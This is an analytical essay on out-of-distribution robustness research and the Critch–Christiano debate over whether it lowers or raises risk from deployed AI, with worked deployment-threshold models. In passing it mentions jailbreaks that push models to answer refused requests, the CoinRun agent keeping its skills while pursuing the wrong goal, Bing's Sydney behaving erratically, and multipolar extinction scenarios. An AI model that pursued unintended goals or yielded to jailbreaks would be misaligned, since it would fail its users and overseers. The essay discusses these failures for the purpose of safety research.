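# Out-of-distribution robustness research and whether it reduces the risk from deployed AI systems

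## Distribution shift, robustness research and the question in dispute

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train or test an AI system and the data the system receives after deployment. It can cause a system that passed its tests to fail once deployed. Out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness is how well a system keeps a desired property, such as accuracy or safe behavior, under distribution shift. A large branch of machine-learning research tries to improve it. Researchers disagree about whether this work makes deployed AI systems safer, because a developer with a more robust system may deploy it sooner, or in settings where a less robust one would have been useless.

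### A tumour classifier at a new hospital

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets for studying shifts that arise in real applications. One consists of small patches from scanned images of stained lymph node tissue, and the task is to decide whether a patch contains tumour. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes a training set of 302,436 patches from three hospitals and a shifted test set of 85,054 patches from a different hospital. An ordinary neural network correctly classified 93.2% of unseen patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% of those from the new one. Half of the patches contain tumour, so guessing at random would score 50%, and the network's advantage over guessing fell from 43.2 to 20.3 percentage points at the new hospital.

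That drop looks larger than a typical one for two reasons. The 93.2% is inflated because the fresh patches came from the same 30 slides as the training patches. Koh and colleagues also picked datasets because performance fell sharply on them, and they list other real shifts that reduced performance very little. In *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review of six models, every model did worse on outside data, but overall accuracy was usually only slightly lower.

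A change of hospital can affect a model's performance even when the disease is the same. For the tissue patches, earlier work points mainly to differences in staining as the cause. A study of chest X-rays shows a more troubling mechanism. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on X-rays from two American hospital systems and tested them at a third. The networks' AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the disease above one without it, was 0.931 on new images from the two training systems and 0.815 at the third. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from one training system and 1.2% of those from the other, so ranking patients by hospital system alone would already score 0.861. A network could also identify which of those two systems an image came from more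 than 99.9% of the time.

Zech and colleagues then tested whether the networks were exploiting this. They built training sets in which the two systems had equal rates of pneumonia, and others in which one system had ten times the rate of the other. The lopsided sets produced higher scores at home and no matching gain at the third system. A test on familiar data had rewarded the network for learning something useless elsewhere. (The third system had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its scores are rough, and in two of the study's five comparisons the networks travelled without a clear loss.)

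Newer models still have this problem. Pathology now relies on foundation models, large networks that learn general features from many slides and are then adapted to particular tasks. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, found them more robust than the older networks. But de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined how ten of these models group images internally and found that in nine of them, images clustered more strongly by hospital than by cancer type.

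### Kinds of shift

A dataset is a sample from a probability distribution over pairs, each with an input *x* (a patch of tissue) and a label *y* (tumour or no tumour). Probability theory allows two ways of splitting that distribution:

*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y*) · *p*(*x* | *y*)

The standard kinds of shift differ in what changes. In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, *p*(*x*), changes, but the right answer for any given input stays the same. A new stain is one example. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses another, a vision model that learned from daytime images and has to work at night. In *concept shift*, the relation between inputs and labels, *p*(*y* | *x*), changes, so the same input now has a different right answer. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang,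 Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking which team Lionel Messi plays for. A language model with older training data may still answer Paris Saint-Germain after his move to Inter Miami. In *label shift*, the answers change in frequency but each kind of case looks the same as before, as when a disease is more common at one hospital than at another.

Shift can also come from new kinds of case, such as a tumour type that no training slide contained. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls this semantic shift. The terminology is inconsistent. Hodge and colleagues use "label shift" for the arrival of a new class, while Yang and colleagues use it for a change in class frequencies.

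The type of shift affects what a remedy can do. Under covariate shift, the correct output for a given input stays the same, so a model can learn a stable relationship. Under concept shift, that relationship changes, and the old data may not show the new one, in which case only newer information will help. Real shifts are usually mixtures. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain, where the vehicles, weather and road layout differ. The correct side to drive on also differs, even though an empty two-way road may look much the same in both countries.

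Engineers also define a system's operating conditions, which are the places, tasks and inputs for which it is approved or intended. The driving industry calls these the "operational design domain". Data can fall within these conditions and still be unfamiliar to the model. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector in a car for the European market. Chinese signs are outside its operating conditions, but a European sign that rarely appears in the training images is within them, and the detector may still miss it. Better performance on rare European signs helps drivers who already own the car, while better performance on Chinese signs helps nobody until the maker sells the car in China, which would also expose it to many other unfamiliar conditions.

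### What robustness researchers do

Much of the field works on changing how models are trained. The simplest approach is to train on more varied data, or to rotate, blur or recolour the existing images. Training data often come from several known sources, such as hospitals, and another approach changes the training objective to take account of them. Koh and colleagues tried three such methods. CORAL penalises a network when the means and covariances of its internal features differ between sources. IRM (invariant risk minimisation) penalises features whose best classifier differs between sources, in the hope that the remaining features reflect the disease and not the hospital. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the error on whichever source the network currently handles worst. On most of the ten datasets, none of the three clearly beat ordinary training.

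*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a method for pathology that uses a public set of tissue samples that a laboratory stained in 13 ways and imaged on seven scanners. Fine-tuning makes a model's internal representations of the same spot more similar across two combinations of stain and scanner, and its representations of different spots less similar. Because all the candidate matches for a spot share one stain and one scanner, the model cannot find the right one by recognising the stain or scanner. The method made all seven foundation models in the study more robust to differences between hospitals, but several also became worse calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matched their accuracy less well.

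Calibration matters because a second line of work tries to detect unfamiliar inputs instead of handling them correctly. One of the oldest detectors flags an input when the classifier gives its top answer a low probability. Others measure how far a new input lies from the training data, or run a separate model alongside the main one. A flag is useful only if a person then takes over or the system falls back on a safe action such as stopping. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) point out in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* that too many false alarms can lead operators to stop paying attention.

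The case for detecting distribution shift is that training doesn't always determine the right behaviour in a new situation. Benjamin Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered surface and now finds a vase in the way. Its training doesn't settle whether breaking the vase is bad, so Plaut proposes that the robot notice the situation is new and ask. A real example comes from the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent jumped gaps and dodged enemies as skilfully as before, but it ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand wall. Because a system can keep its skills while pursuing the wrong goal, researchers who call it robust need to specify which property it is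 supposed to keep.

The remaining activity is testing on shifted data. Some tests use artificial shifts, such as photographs with added noise, because experimenters can control them exactly. Others use natural shifts, such as data from new hospitals, countries or users. Koh and colleagues built *WILDS*, a collection of natural shifts, because success on artificial shifts does not guarantee success on natural ones.

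Nobody intends any of these shifts, but attackers can also create shifts deliberately. Hendrycks and colleagues give stop signs as an example of the unplanned kind, since a sign can be tilted, half hidden, printed on a shirt, or held upside down by a traffic officer. An attacker can rework a piece of malicious software until a detector lets it through. People also craft jailbreaks, which are inputs meant to get a language model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, and Plaut counts these as a type of distribution shift too. If an input that causes a failure turns up once in 10,000 ordinary uses, testers can estimate its frequency from a large enough sample, but an attacker who finds it can send it every time. Methods for handling the two kinds of shift overlap, since training on worst-case inputs can also help with natural shift, but a failure rate measured in ordinary use is a poor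 guide to how a system will perform under attack.

### Reliability, date and harm

Reliability is the share of uses in which a system does what it should under stated conditions. Robustness is how much of that reliability remains after a distribution shift. A classifier that is right 60% of the time at every hospital is robust but unreliable. One that is right 99% of the time at one hospital and 70% elsewhere is fragile, but it is reliable enough for the first hospital to use on its own slides.

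Arguments about the value of robustness research tend to run together three quantities. *Reliability at deployment* is the reliability that a system has on the day it goes into use. The *date of deployment* is when that day comes. *Total harm* is what the failures add up to over some period:

total harm = number of uses × failure rate × average harm per failure

The number of uses depends on how many people adopt the system and how early they start. Over a fixed period, such as the next ten years, deploying it a year sooner adds a year of uses. The formula accounts for the deployment date in this way, but the date can also matter in other ways, such as which rules and trained staff are in place by then.

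The failure rate is one minus the reliability, in the conditions where people use the system. It is an average over those conditions, so it can change when their mix changes. The tumour classifier has error rates of 6.8% on patches from familiar hospitals and 29.7% on patches from the new one. If a tenth of its work comes from new hospitals, it makes about 91 errors per 1,000 patches. If robustness training cuts the error rate at new hospitals to 20%, errors fall to about 81 per 1,000 with the same mix of work. But if many more hospitals adopt the classifier because of the improvement, and half of its work now comes from new hospitals, errors rise to 134 per 1,000, even though the classifier is better at new hospitals and no worse at the old ones. The 20% and the shares of work are invented, and with other values errors could fall instead.

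Average harm per failure depends on what safeguards exist to catch the system's errors. A missed tumour does little harm if a pathologist catches it an hour later. The average can also hide a few extremely harmful failures. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market conditions and erased about a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes.

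The formula counts only harm from failures, not harm from systems that work as their owners intend. It also leaves out a system's benefits and the mistakes of whoever would otherwise have done the work, so a rise in total harm does not show that deployment was an error.

The usual view is that robustness research lowers the risk from deployed AI systems. An entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* assumes that better performance on unfamiliar data means fewer unexpected failures. The AI researcher Andrew Critch disagreed in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), where he scored the field 1 out of 10 for its help in preventing human extinction. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disputed that judgement in the comments. The dispute is over what developers and users do with a gain in robustness. They may deploy a system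 earlier, at the same reliability they would have accepted anyway. They may deploy it at the same time as they would have without the gain, so that users get a more reliable system. Or they may use it in harder conditions, where failures are more frequent. A single gain can have all three effects, and the size of each is an empirical question whose answer may differ for a chatbot, a driverless car and a tumour classifier.

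## The argument between Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano

Critch's low score for robustness research reflects only how much he thinks it helps with "AI existential safety", which he defines as preventing AI from posing risks as bad as human extinction or worse. He treats this as separate from AI safety in general, which also covers matters such as self-driving car crashes. He rated ten research areas this way and called the ratings entirely subjective. OOD robustness tied for last, at 1 out of 10, with preference learning (teaching AI systems what people want). The top score was 8, for accountability and for interpretability (the study of how models work internally).

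The ratings account for every likely use of the research, so an area scores lower if companies will probably use it in ways that raise the risk. Robustness research can therefore score 1 even if robustness training helps a tumour classifier find tumours. But Critch bases the score mainly on a claim about how developers decide when to deploy, and if that claim is right, it should apply to hospital software too.

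### Critch's case

Critch expects companies to use progress in robustness mainly to deploy more AI sooner. He also thinks researchers in the field seldom think at length about society or how people interact, which leaves them unaware of the consequences of the technologies they help build. He makes an exception for a 2018 paper by the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich on robust AI and robust human organisations, but notes that it had only eight citations.

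Critch thinks earlier deployment is worse because society needs time to agree on international treaties about the use of AI. He also expects the hardest dangers to come from interactions among many AI systems and institutions, and making one system more robust does little to reduce those dangers.

Companies also have a strong commercial reason to pay for robustness research themselves, because they can't roll out AI products that break in new conditions. Critch rated the field's neglect at 5 out of 10 for 2015 and 3 for 2020, and he forecast 1 for 2030. This is slightly at odds with his worry about speeding up deployment. If a company would have made the same improvement six months later anyway, an outside researcher who makes it now brings deployment forward by six months at most. A strong commercial incentive therefore reduces both the good and the harm that an extra researcher can do.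 That is consistent with a score near the bottom of the scale, but it gives no reason to think the work is dangerous.

Critch doesn't call it dangerous. He even recommends the field to people who worry about extinction, for what it can teach them. Suppose that companies, people and AI systems carry out some risky operation a million times, such as putting a system into a new setting, and that each operation has the same small, independent chance of causing a disaster. To be 55% sure that no disaster happens, the probability *p* that a single operation is safe has to satisfy

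*p*^1,000,000 = 0.55, so *p* ≈ 0.9999994

A thousand safe trials are far too few to establish that. An operation that fails once in a thousand times on average has about a 37% chance of completing a thousand trials without a failure. The setting also changes between the trials and the later uses, and Critch describes the whole problem as a special case of OOD robustness.

### What decides the day of deployment

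Christiano suspected that Critch was assuming developers release a system once its reliability reaches some fixed level X. On that assumption, research would change when systems reach X, but users would get reliability X either way.

Christiano thought it more plausible that developers weigh several qualities when deciding whether to deploy a system. In his example, a developer deploys once reliability plus speed reaches some level Y. If robustness improves, the developer can reach Y with a slower system, so users get a system that is slower but more reliable than it would otherwise have been. He counted this as a benefit if developers want their systems to behave well but don't know how to make them do so consistently.

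Critch confirmed that he was more or less assuming a fixed reliability bar for deployment. He said reliability dominates real deployment decisions so much that treating it as the only factor seemed roughly correct to him. On that view, progress in robustness mostly makes deployment happen a bit earlier. He thought the research had little direct value for humanity's long-term fate, but he wasn't asking anyone to fear it for speeding up deployment, and he would oppose keeping it out of discussion.

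Neither Critch nor Christiano offered data. "Dominant" is also weaker than "only", and if speed or cost has even a small weight in the decision, users can get some of a robustness gain as greater reliability. How much they get depends on the weights, which surveys of deployers can help estimate.

The two returned to the point in 2021, under Critch's follow-up post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The post describes scenarios in which AI leads to human extinction without any single person, organisation or machine being the cause. Christiano noticed that people in these scenarios choose AI for its greater capability even though it is less reliably aligned with their wishes. That choice is hard to reconcile with a world in which only reliability matters. Critch answered that reliability has to meet a threshold but need not be maximised. He expected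 the usual threshold to be "reliable enough to give the system's owners a competitive advantage", a much lower standard than "reliable enough for humanity to survive".

This version of his argument is better, but it is also a different argument. A developer who thinks this way cares about reliability only until it meets the standard, and then about capability, so they can trade any extra reliability for capability. The standard is also based on the owner's interests, so a trading program that reliably makes money for its owner would meet it, even if a market full of such programs is prone to crashes.

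The talk *Sociotechnical AI safety* describes a related problem as the "ditch of danger". Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful well before anyone can trust it, and the incentive to deploy it is then huge because most of the catastrophic risk falls on other people. If that is right, early progress can raise total harm by making systems useful enough to deploy, and later progress can lower it again, so a single score for a whole field would average over both stages.

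### Whether research can raise the bar

Christiano also objected to Critch's view of what robustness research is for. Developers can check whether a system has some property P before release, but they also need it to have P afterwards. Christiano wrote that the goal of the field is basically to work out how to ensure this. He guessed that Critch thought this was the easy part of the problem, or that the field was making no real progress on it. He said many people have the opposite intuition and expect much of the harm from AI to come from behaviour that developers would have recognised as bad if they had seen it during training. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin is a small example, since anyone who had seen it do so in training would have known something was wrong. Robustness research helps a lot with failures of that kind, but much less with the ones Critch fears most, where each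 system might pass any test given to it alone.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, based his argument on Critch's own account of how technical work does good. Critch thinks research helps most when it prepares for what he calls governance demands, meaning social and political pressure on companies to, for example, make AI fair or keep it from causing extinction. Companies find it harder to call a demand impossible when a technique for meeting it is one year away than when it is ten years away. Shah pointed out that most such demands will amount to "make your AI systems satisfy property P", where P is vague. Developers then have to decide which behaviour counts as P and train the system towards it, and they need robustness methods to make P hold in every situation. He expected this approach to work within a decade for some demands, such as that language systems should almost never deceive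 people into thinking they are human.

Shah's reply to Critch is the strongest because it holds even if developers consider only reliability. Critch's model keeps the required level of reliability fixed at X. But a regulator who knows that a stricter standard is achievable can require it, which raises X and gives users the added reliability.

A lack of techniques may not be what keeps standards for AI systems low. Koen Holtman, who had worked for a company that makes medical equipment, described the rules that such companies already face, including for diagnostic devices that contain AI. They must document every step of development and quality assurance, and a regulator can audit the records and keep the product off the market. Holtman said governments could demand the same of other powerful AI systems without any technical innovation. He was discussing interpretability, fairness and accountability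 research, but his argument also applies to robustness research. If the obstacle to stricter rules is political, better robustness methods may not change the rules.

The commenter Nisan, writing about alignment research and not robustness in particular, asked whether a company's own safety standard is high enough. Nisan would have accepted Critch's claim if AI products that pass internal review and don't immediately bring lawsuits could be trusted not to end the world. Nisan doubted that they could, and concluded that alignment needs special effort because the free market might not supply it. That is a good reason to want a higher standard but a weaker reason to expect research alone to help, since on Critch's model better methods let a company pass the same inadequate review sooner. Nisan also suggested that better techniques would make it easier to demand safer products, which addresses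 this difficulty in the same way as Shah's suggestion.

### RLHF and ChatGPT

Critch gave preference learning the same score as robustness, for much the same reason. Within about two years, ChatGPT had been trained with one of its methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the second rates highly. Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 as a step towards harder alignment methods. Critch lists a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues among the most instructive works in preference learning. RLHF is a good case for checking whether safety research mostly speeds up deployment.

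Christiano defended research on RLHF in early 2023. He argued that researchers need to get simple methods working before they can study how those methods fail, and that more ambitious proposals use the same techniques. In response to the concern that RLHF sped up AI progress, he said he thought it mattered little to profits at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that other people would have developed it once it was worth money. In a footnote added much later, he made what he called a wild guess that his own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI might have sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

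One commenter found this baffling so soon after the launch of ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users after two months. The commenter thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. They estimated that ChatGPT had led to around $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and they gave RLHF most of the credit.

Christiano instead credited the fact that ChatGPT was a conversational assistant that ordinary people could easily try, and that the public had not noticed how far language models had come since GPT-3. OpenAI also had two earlier models that could be compared, text-davinci-002, which learned from examples of good answers, and text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen head-to-head results in which the difference was real but modest. The comparison is rough because OpenAI may have changed other parts of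 the training too.

The comparison may also measure the wrong thing. One participant suggested that RLHF and training on good examples differ only modestly in how often they produce good answers but more in how well they prevent bad ones, which matter a lot in deciding whether to launch. Another pointed out that scores on ordinary tasks reveal little about deliberate abuse. So the dispute about RLHF depended partly on OOD robustness. If RLHF mattered because it made a chatbot dependable enough to release, the case largely fits what Critch would have predicted. If a chatbot trained on good examples would have been released at about the same time and been nearly as popular, RLHF had little effect on the release date and added some quality.

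Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved erratically with users in early 2023. Christiano's critic guessed that Microsoft had built it without RLHF, and took its behavior as proof that such a product wasn't commercially viable. Another commenter noted that Sydney repeated itself in a way that older models without RLHF did not, which suggests that Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

The two sides' estimates of the effect were closer than their arguments had sounded. The critic thought that total investment in AI was between $200 billion and $500 billion a year, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano could accept that. He estimated that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, would arrive one to four weeks later. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks. These are guesses about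 ChatGPT as a whole, and the RLHF research accounts for only part of its effect. The critic credited RLHF with at least half, which would be at least four to eight weeks, while Christiano's view implies that RLHF's share was well below his estimate of one to four weeks for the whole product.

Someone also argued that if incentives would have led others to build RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, for good or ill. He replied that doing things sooner matters, and that this is the main effect anything has in most of science and engineering. That's a fair answer, but it applies to the research's harms as well as its benefits.

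### Critch's wider claim

By 2024 Critch had extended his argument from two fields to all of them. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch (2024) argues that no technical advance is safe in itself, because its effect depends on who uses it and how. He says advances in safety and alignment almost always bring advanced AI closer, because companies almost immediately use any new way of making AI do what they want, both in products and in their own development tools. An obedient AI can also help its user build a dangerous one. He bases this on about fifteen years of watching the debate and doesn't estimate the size of the speed-up. *reframing ai safety as a neverending institutional challenge* makes a similar claim about alignment work at the leading companies.

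Critch gave interpretability 8 out of 10 in 2020, and in 2024 he listed it among the advances that could speed up a race between developers. He may well still think it valuable. But if nearly all safety research hastens deployment, that effect can't explain why one field scores 1 and another 8. The difference has to come from the other considerations, such as how much a field helps governments and the public hold companies to account, and whether companies would pay for it anyway.

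Critch also denies that faster AI development is always worse. He thinks a long delay could let computing power pile up, so that AGI arrives abruptly when somebody finally builds it. He was also glad that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly, because it showed the public what was coming. He advises researchers to work out who will use their results and how. One reader objected that this asks too much, because if the greatest danger is AI that pursues goals nobody chose, making AI more obedient helps on average, even if it also speeds up development and the researcher doesn't know who will use the work.

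Christiano ended up closer to Critch on this than their first exchange suggests. In his defence of RLHF, he denied that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment, and he said researchers should be able to name an important failure that their work addresses. One of the projects that excited him most was robustness when developers cannot train on examples from actual use, or when even very rare failures matter.

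### Disagreements about facts and about risks

Critch and Christiano disagree partly about facts, such as whether developers give reliability so much weight that other qualities hardly count, and how long companies would have taken to develop RLHF without Christiano's team. Outsiders may struggle to answer these questions. When the two dropped the subject of deployment dates in 2021, Critch remarked that much of the relevant information about companies' plans and standards was under non-disclosure agreements.

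Other parts of the disagreement depend on how large one thinks each risk is. Christiano suspected from the start that this explained most of the disagreement, and Shah agreed. Critch thinks catastrophe is most likely to come from problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators. Shah had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI systems trying to do the wrong thing at about 10% if nobody made a special effort to prevent it, and he was much more optimistic than Critch that ordinary governance would handle the other risks. Someone with Shah's estimates has a good reason to work on robustness even if it brings deployment forward a little, but on Critch's estimates that work doesn't address most of the risk.

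Critch and Christiano could also agree on how many weeks were lost to a piece of research and still disagree about whether it was worth doing, because they would weigh the lost time differently. For Critch, a lost month mainly means one less month to negotiate treaties, though he makes exceptions. Christiano thinks most of the useful safety work will happen once researchers have systems that are close to being dangerous. He also thinks holding back progress now makes later progress faster and more abrupt, which cancels most of the benefit of the delay.

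## What deployment thresholds imply, worked out with numbers

Critch and Christiano disagreed about whether developers wait for a fixed level of reliability or weigh reliability against other qualities. The simple model below covers both possibilities. Christiano gave only a verbal example, so the algebra goes beyond what either of them wrote. The numbers are invented unless a source is cited.

### Two qualities and one threshold

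Suppose a developer scores a system's reliability, *r*, and its speed, *s*, in points. Reliability rises by *a* points a year and speed by *b* points. The developer gives reliability a weight *w* and speed a weight *v*, and deploys the system on the day when

*w*·*r* + *v*·*s* = *Y*

where *Y* is the deployment threshold. The weighted score climbs by *wa* + *vb* each year. Now suppose that, some time before deployment, a research result raises reliability by *D* points at a stroke and changes nothing else. The score jumps by *wD*, so the system reaches the threshold sooner:

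time gained = *wD* / (*wa* + *vb*)

An earlier launch also leaves less time for ordinary progress, which would have added *a* points of reliability a year. Subtracting that loss from *D* leaves

extra reliability at deployment = *D* · *vb* / (*wa* + *vb*)

The fraction *vb* / (*wa* + *vb*) is the *pass-through*, the part of a robustness gain that users get as higher reliability at deployment. It equals the share of yearly progress towards the threshold that comes from speed.

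If *a* = 2, *b* = 6, *D* = 4 and both weights are 1, the score climbs 8 points a year, so a gain of 4 points brings deployment forward by half a year. Reliability would have risen by 1 point in that half-year, so users get a system that is 3 points more reliable and 3 points slower than it would have been.

If reliability has a weight of 9 and speed a weight of 1, the score rises 24 points a year and the research adds 36 points. Deployment comes 1.5 years earlier, and users get 1 more point of reliability and 9 fewer points of speed. Reliability dominates this decision, much as Critch thought it does in practice, but a quarter of the reliability gain still reaches users. At these growth rates, the share that reaches users falls to 10% only when reliability has 27 times the weight of speed. In Critch's simplified version, where speed has no weight, deployment comes two years earlier and reliability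 at deployment stays the same.

A ratio such as 9 to 1 means little without specified units, because a point of speed could be a millisecond or a halving of the response time. The pass-through doesn't have this problem, because changing the units changes *v* and *b* in opposite directions and leaves their product unchanged.

### When one quality stops improving

If speed has stopped improving, *b* is zero, so the pass-through is also zero whatever the weights. The developer may still care a great deal about speed, but waiting would have improved only reliability, and the research makes that wait unnecessary. With the numbers above, the system is deployed two years earlier and is exactly as reliable as it would have been. Christiano's observation that developers weigh several qualities is therefore not enough to show that users benefit, because at least one quality other than reliability must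 also be improving.

If reliability would otherwise have stayed flat, *a* is zero and users get the whole gain. With equal weights, the system is deployed eight months earlier and is 4 points more reliable, because waiting those eight months would not have improved reliability. If neither quality is improving, a research gain can determine whether anyone deploys the system at all.

The cost of running AI, which could replace speed in the model, is still falling fast. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms alone cut the price of a given level of performance about threefold a year. The research group Epoch AI measured the total fall in price and found rates from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task and the level of performance, though it was unsure that the fastest would last. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts growth in AI chip performance per dollar at 49%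 a year since 2023.

That wide range of prices matters less than it seems to. If a developer values every tenfold price cut equally, a 900-fold fall is worth only about three times as much as a 9-fold one. Tripling *b* from 6 to 18 raises the pass-through from 75% to 90% with equal weights, and from 25% to 50% with weights of 9 and 1.

Reliability may be improving more slowly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models as agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases. They found only small improvements in reliability across 24 months of releases. A low *a* and a high *b* would make the pass-through high.

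But they define reliability separately from how often an agent succeeds. Their overall score averages how consistently an agent behaves when it repeats a task, how well it copes with faults and rephrased instructions, and how well its stated confidence predicts success. An agent that fails the same half of its tasks every time can score well on consistency. Success rates rose faster than this score, so for a buyer who mainly wants to know how often the agent gets the job done, *a* is larger and the pass-through is lower. The price figures also need care, since developers can spend a saving on running a bigger model and leave the price unchanged.

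### Separate minimums

A weighted sum allows high speed to make up for poor reliability. Some deployers would never accept that, and may instead set a minimum for each quality. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a sandboxed pilot into production. They also keep safety out of their overall average, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% could still have a good average.

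If the developer sets separate minimums for reliability and speed, the system launches when it has met both. If it is already reliable enough but still too slow, a 4-point robustness gain does not change the launch date, and users get the full 4 points.

If the developer is waiting for reliability, the gain brings the launch forward until speed becomes the obstacle. Suppose reliability improves by 2 points a year, and the system will be fast enough a year before it is reliable enough. A gain of 4 points would bring the reliability date forward by two years, but the launch can move by only one. Launching a year earlier forgoes the 2 points that year would have added, so users get the other 2. If the system were fast enough two years before it was reliable enough, they would get none. The same research result can have a pass-through anywhere from zero to 100%, and a developer could narrow that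 range considerably by saying what is currently holding up the launch.

Minimums can also turn a gain into wider use. *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) considers a neural network that classifies the pixels in images of roads and rejects those that look too unfamiliar. It assumes two requirements: the risk of misclassification must not exceed 15%, and the network must classify at least 50% of the pixels. Engineers can then choose the rejection setting that covers the most pixels at the accepted level of risk. If they later get a better network and repeat the procedure, it will classify more pixels at the same risk. (The requirements are for the network alone, and a complete perception system would face stricter ones.)

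### Research that speeds up progress

A new training method may make reliability improve faster from then on, rather than raise it once. Suppose the weights are equal and the system is 24 points short of the threshold. If its score rises 8 points a year, it will launch in three years, with reliability up 6 points. If research doubles *a* from 2 to 4, the score will rise 10 points a year and the system will launch in 2.4 years, with reliability up 9.6 points. Users therefore get the system about seven months sooner, and it is 3.6 points more reliable at launch.

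With weights of 9 and 1 and the same three years to go, the launch comes after about 1.7 years and reliability is 0.9 points higher than it would have been. With a fixed reliability bar, the launch comes after 1.5 years and reliability doesn't change.

The general result, writing *a*′ for the new growth rate and *T* for the original wait, is

extra reliability at deployment = (*a*′ − *a*) · *T* · *vb* / (*wa*′ + *vb*)

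By the original launch date, the faster growth would have added 6 points of reliability. With equal weights, 60% of that gain reaches users, compared with 75% of the gain from a single jump. The fraction is lower because reliability now makes up more of the yearly progress, so each month of earlier launch gives up more reliability. A field that permanently speeds up reliability growth therefore also lowers the fraction of each later discovery's gain that reaches users.

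All of this assumes that the developer keeps the same threshold after progress gets easier. Cohen, Eliashberg and Ho (1996), in *New Product Development*, dropped that assumption. In their model, a firm has a limited period in which to sell a product and picks the launch date that earns the most profit. Each day of development is a day of lost sales, but a better product wins a larger share of the market. They proved that a firm able to improve its product faster always launches a better one, but for some speeds of improvement it launches later.

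In one of their examples, the sales window lasts 10 units of time and the best launch date is 3.7. If the firm's speed of improvement doubles, and we ignore the example's very small development costs, the best date moves to 3.1 and the product is about 70% better at launch. A firm with a fixed standard would have launched a product as good as the original at 1.8. So even when only one quality of the product matters, a firm seeking profit may raise its standard as progress gets easier.

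That is a real problem for the fixed-bar assumption, but the result depends on customers noticing better performance and paying for it. They can easily notice a faster program, but most wouldn't notice failures dropping from one in 10,000 uses to one in 20,000.

### Harder conditions

A robustness gain can also lead to more failures if it draws a system into harder conditions, as with the tumour classifier at new hospitals. Suppose a system is 99.9% reliable in easy conditions and 97% reliable in hard ones. Its owner uses it only in easy conditions, so it fails in 0.1% of uses. Robustness research then raises its reliability in hard conditions to 99%, and the owner starts using it there 40% of the time. The failure rate is now

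0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 1% = 0.46%

Out of every 10,000 uses, 46 fail instead of 10.

Whether the failure rate falls depends on how often the owner already used the system in hard conditions. If 40% of uses had already been in hard conditions, the same research would have cut failures from 1.26% to 0.46%. An owner who expands to 40% will still see the failure rate fall if the earlier share was above about 12%.

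The result also depends on who did the hard work before the change. If people did that 40% and failed on 2% of it, the overall failure rate would have been 0.86%, and switching to the improved system would have nearly halved it.

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) also models incoming data as a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs whose proportions change over time. In one experiment, the unfamiliar share rose from zero to 100% in steps of five percentage points. A running estimate of the error followed the true risk well, so an owner can use one to watch for a worsening mix of uses, but the estimate also raised too many false alarms.

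Removing human review has a similar effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy, because a person who reviews its work can catch mistakes before they do damage. Suppose an assistant makes errors in 10% of tasks and a reviewer catches nine in ten of them, so errors get through in 1% of tasks. If research halves the error rate and the owner then stops having the work reviewed, errors get through in 5% of tasks.

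### When growth in use outweighs a lower failure rate

If *N* is the number of uses, *f* is the failure rate and the average harm per failure stays the same, a change raises total harm when

*N*₂ / *N*₁ > *f*₁ / *f*₂

where 1 stands for the situation without the research and 2 for the situation with it. If the failure rate falls from 3% to 1%, use has to more than triple before total harm rises. In the example of harder conditions the failure rate went up, so total harm rises unless use shrinks by more than three-quarters.

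A system that launches earlier gets used more times. Suppose a system would have launched at 95% reliability, and people use it a million times a year from launch. The table shows total failures from launch until ten years after the original launch date, assuming the same single 4-point jump as before.

| How the developer decides | Launch earlier by | Reliability at launch | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
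| No research gain | – | 95% | 500,000 |
| Fixed reliability bar | 2 years | 95% | 600,000 |
| Weights of 9 and 1 | 1.5 years | 96% | 460,000 |
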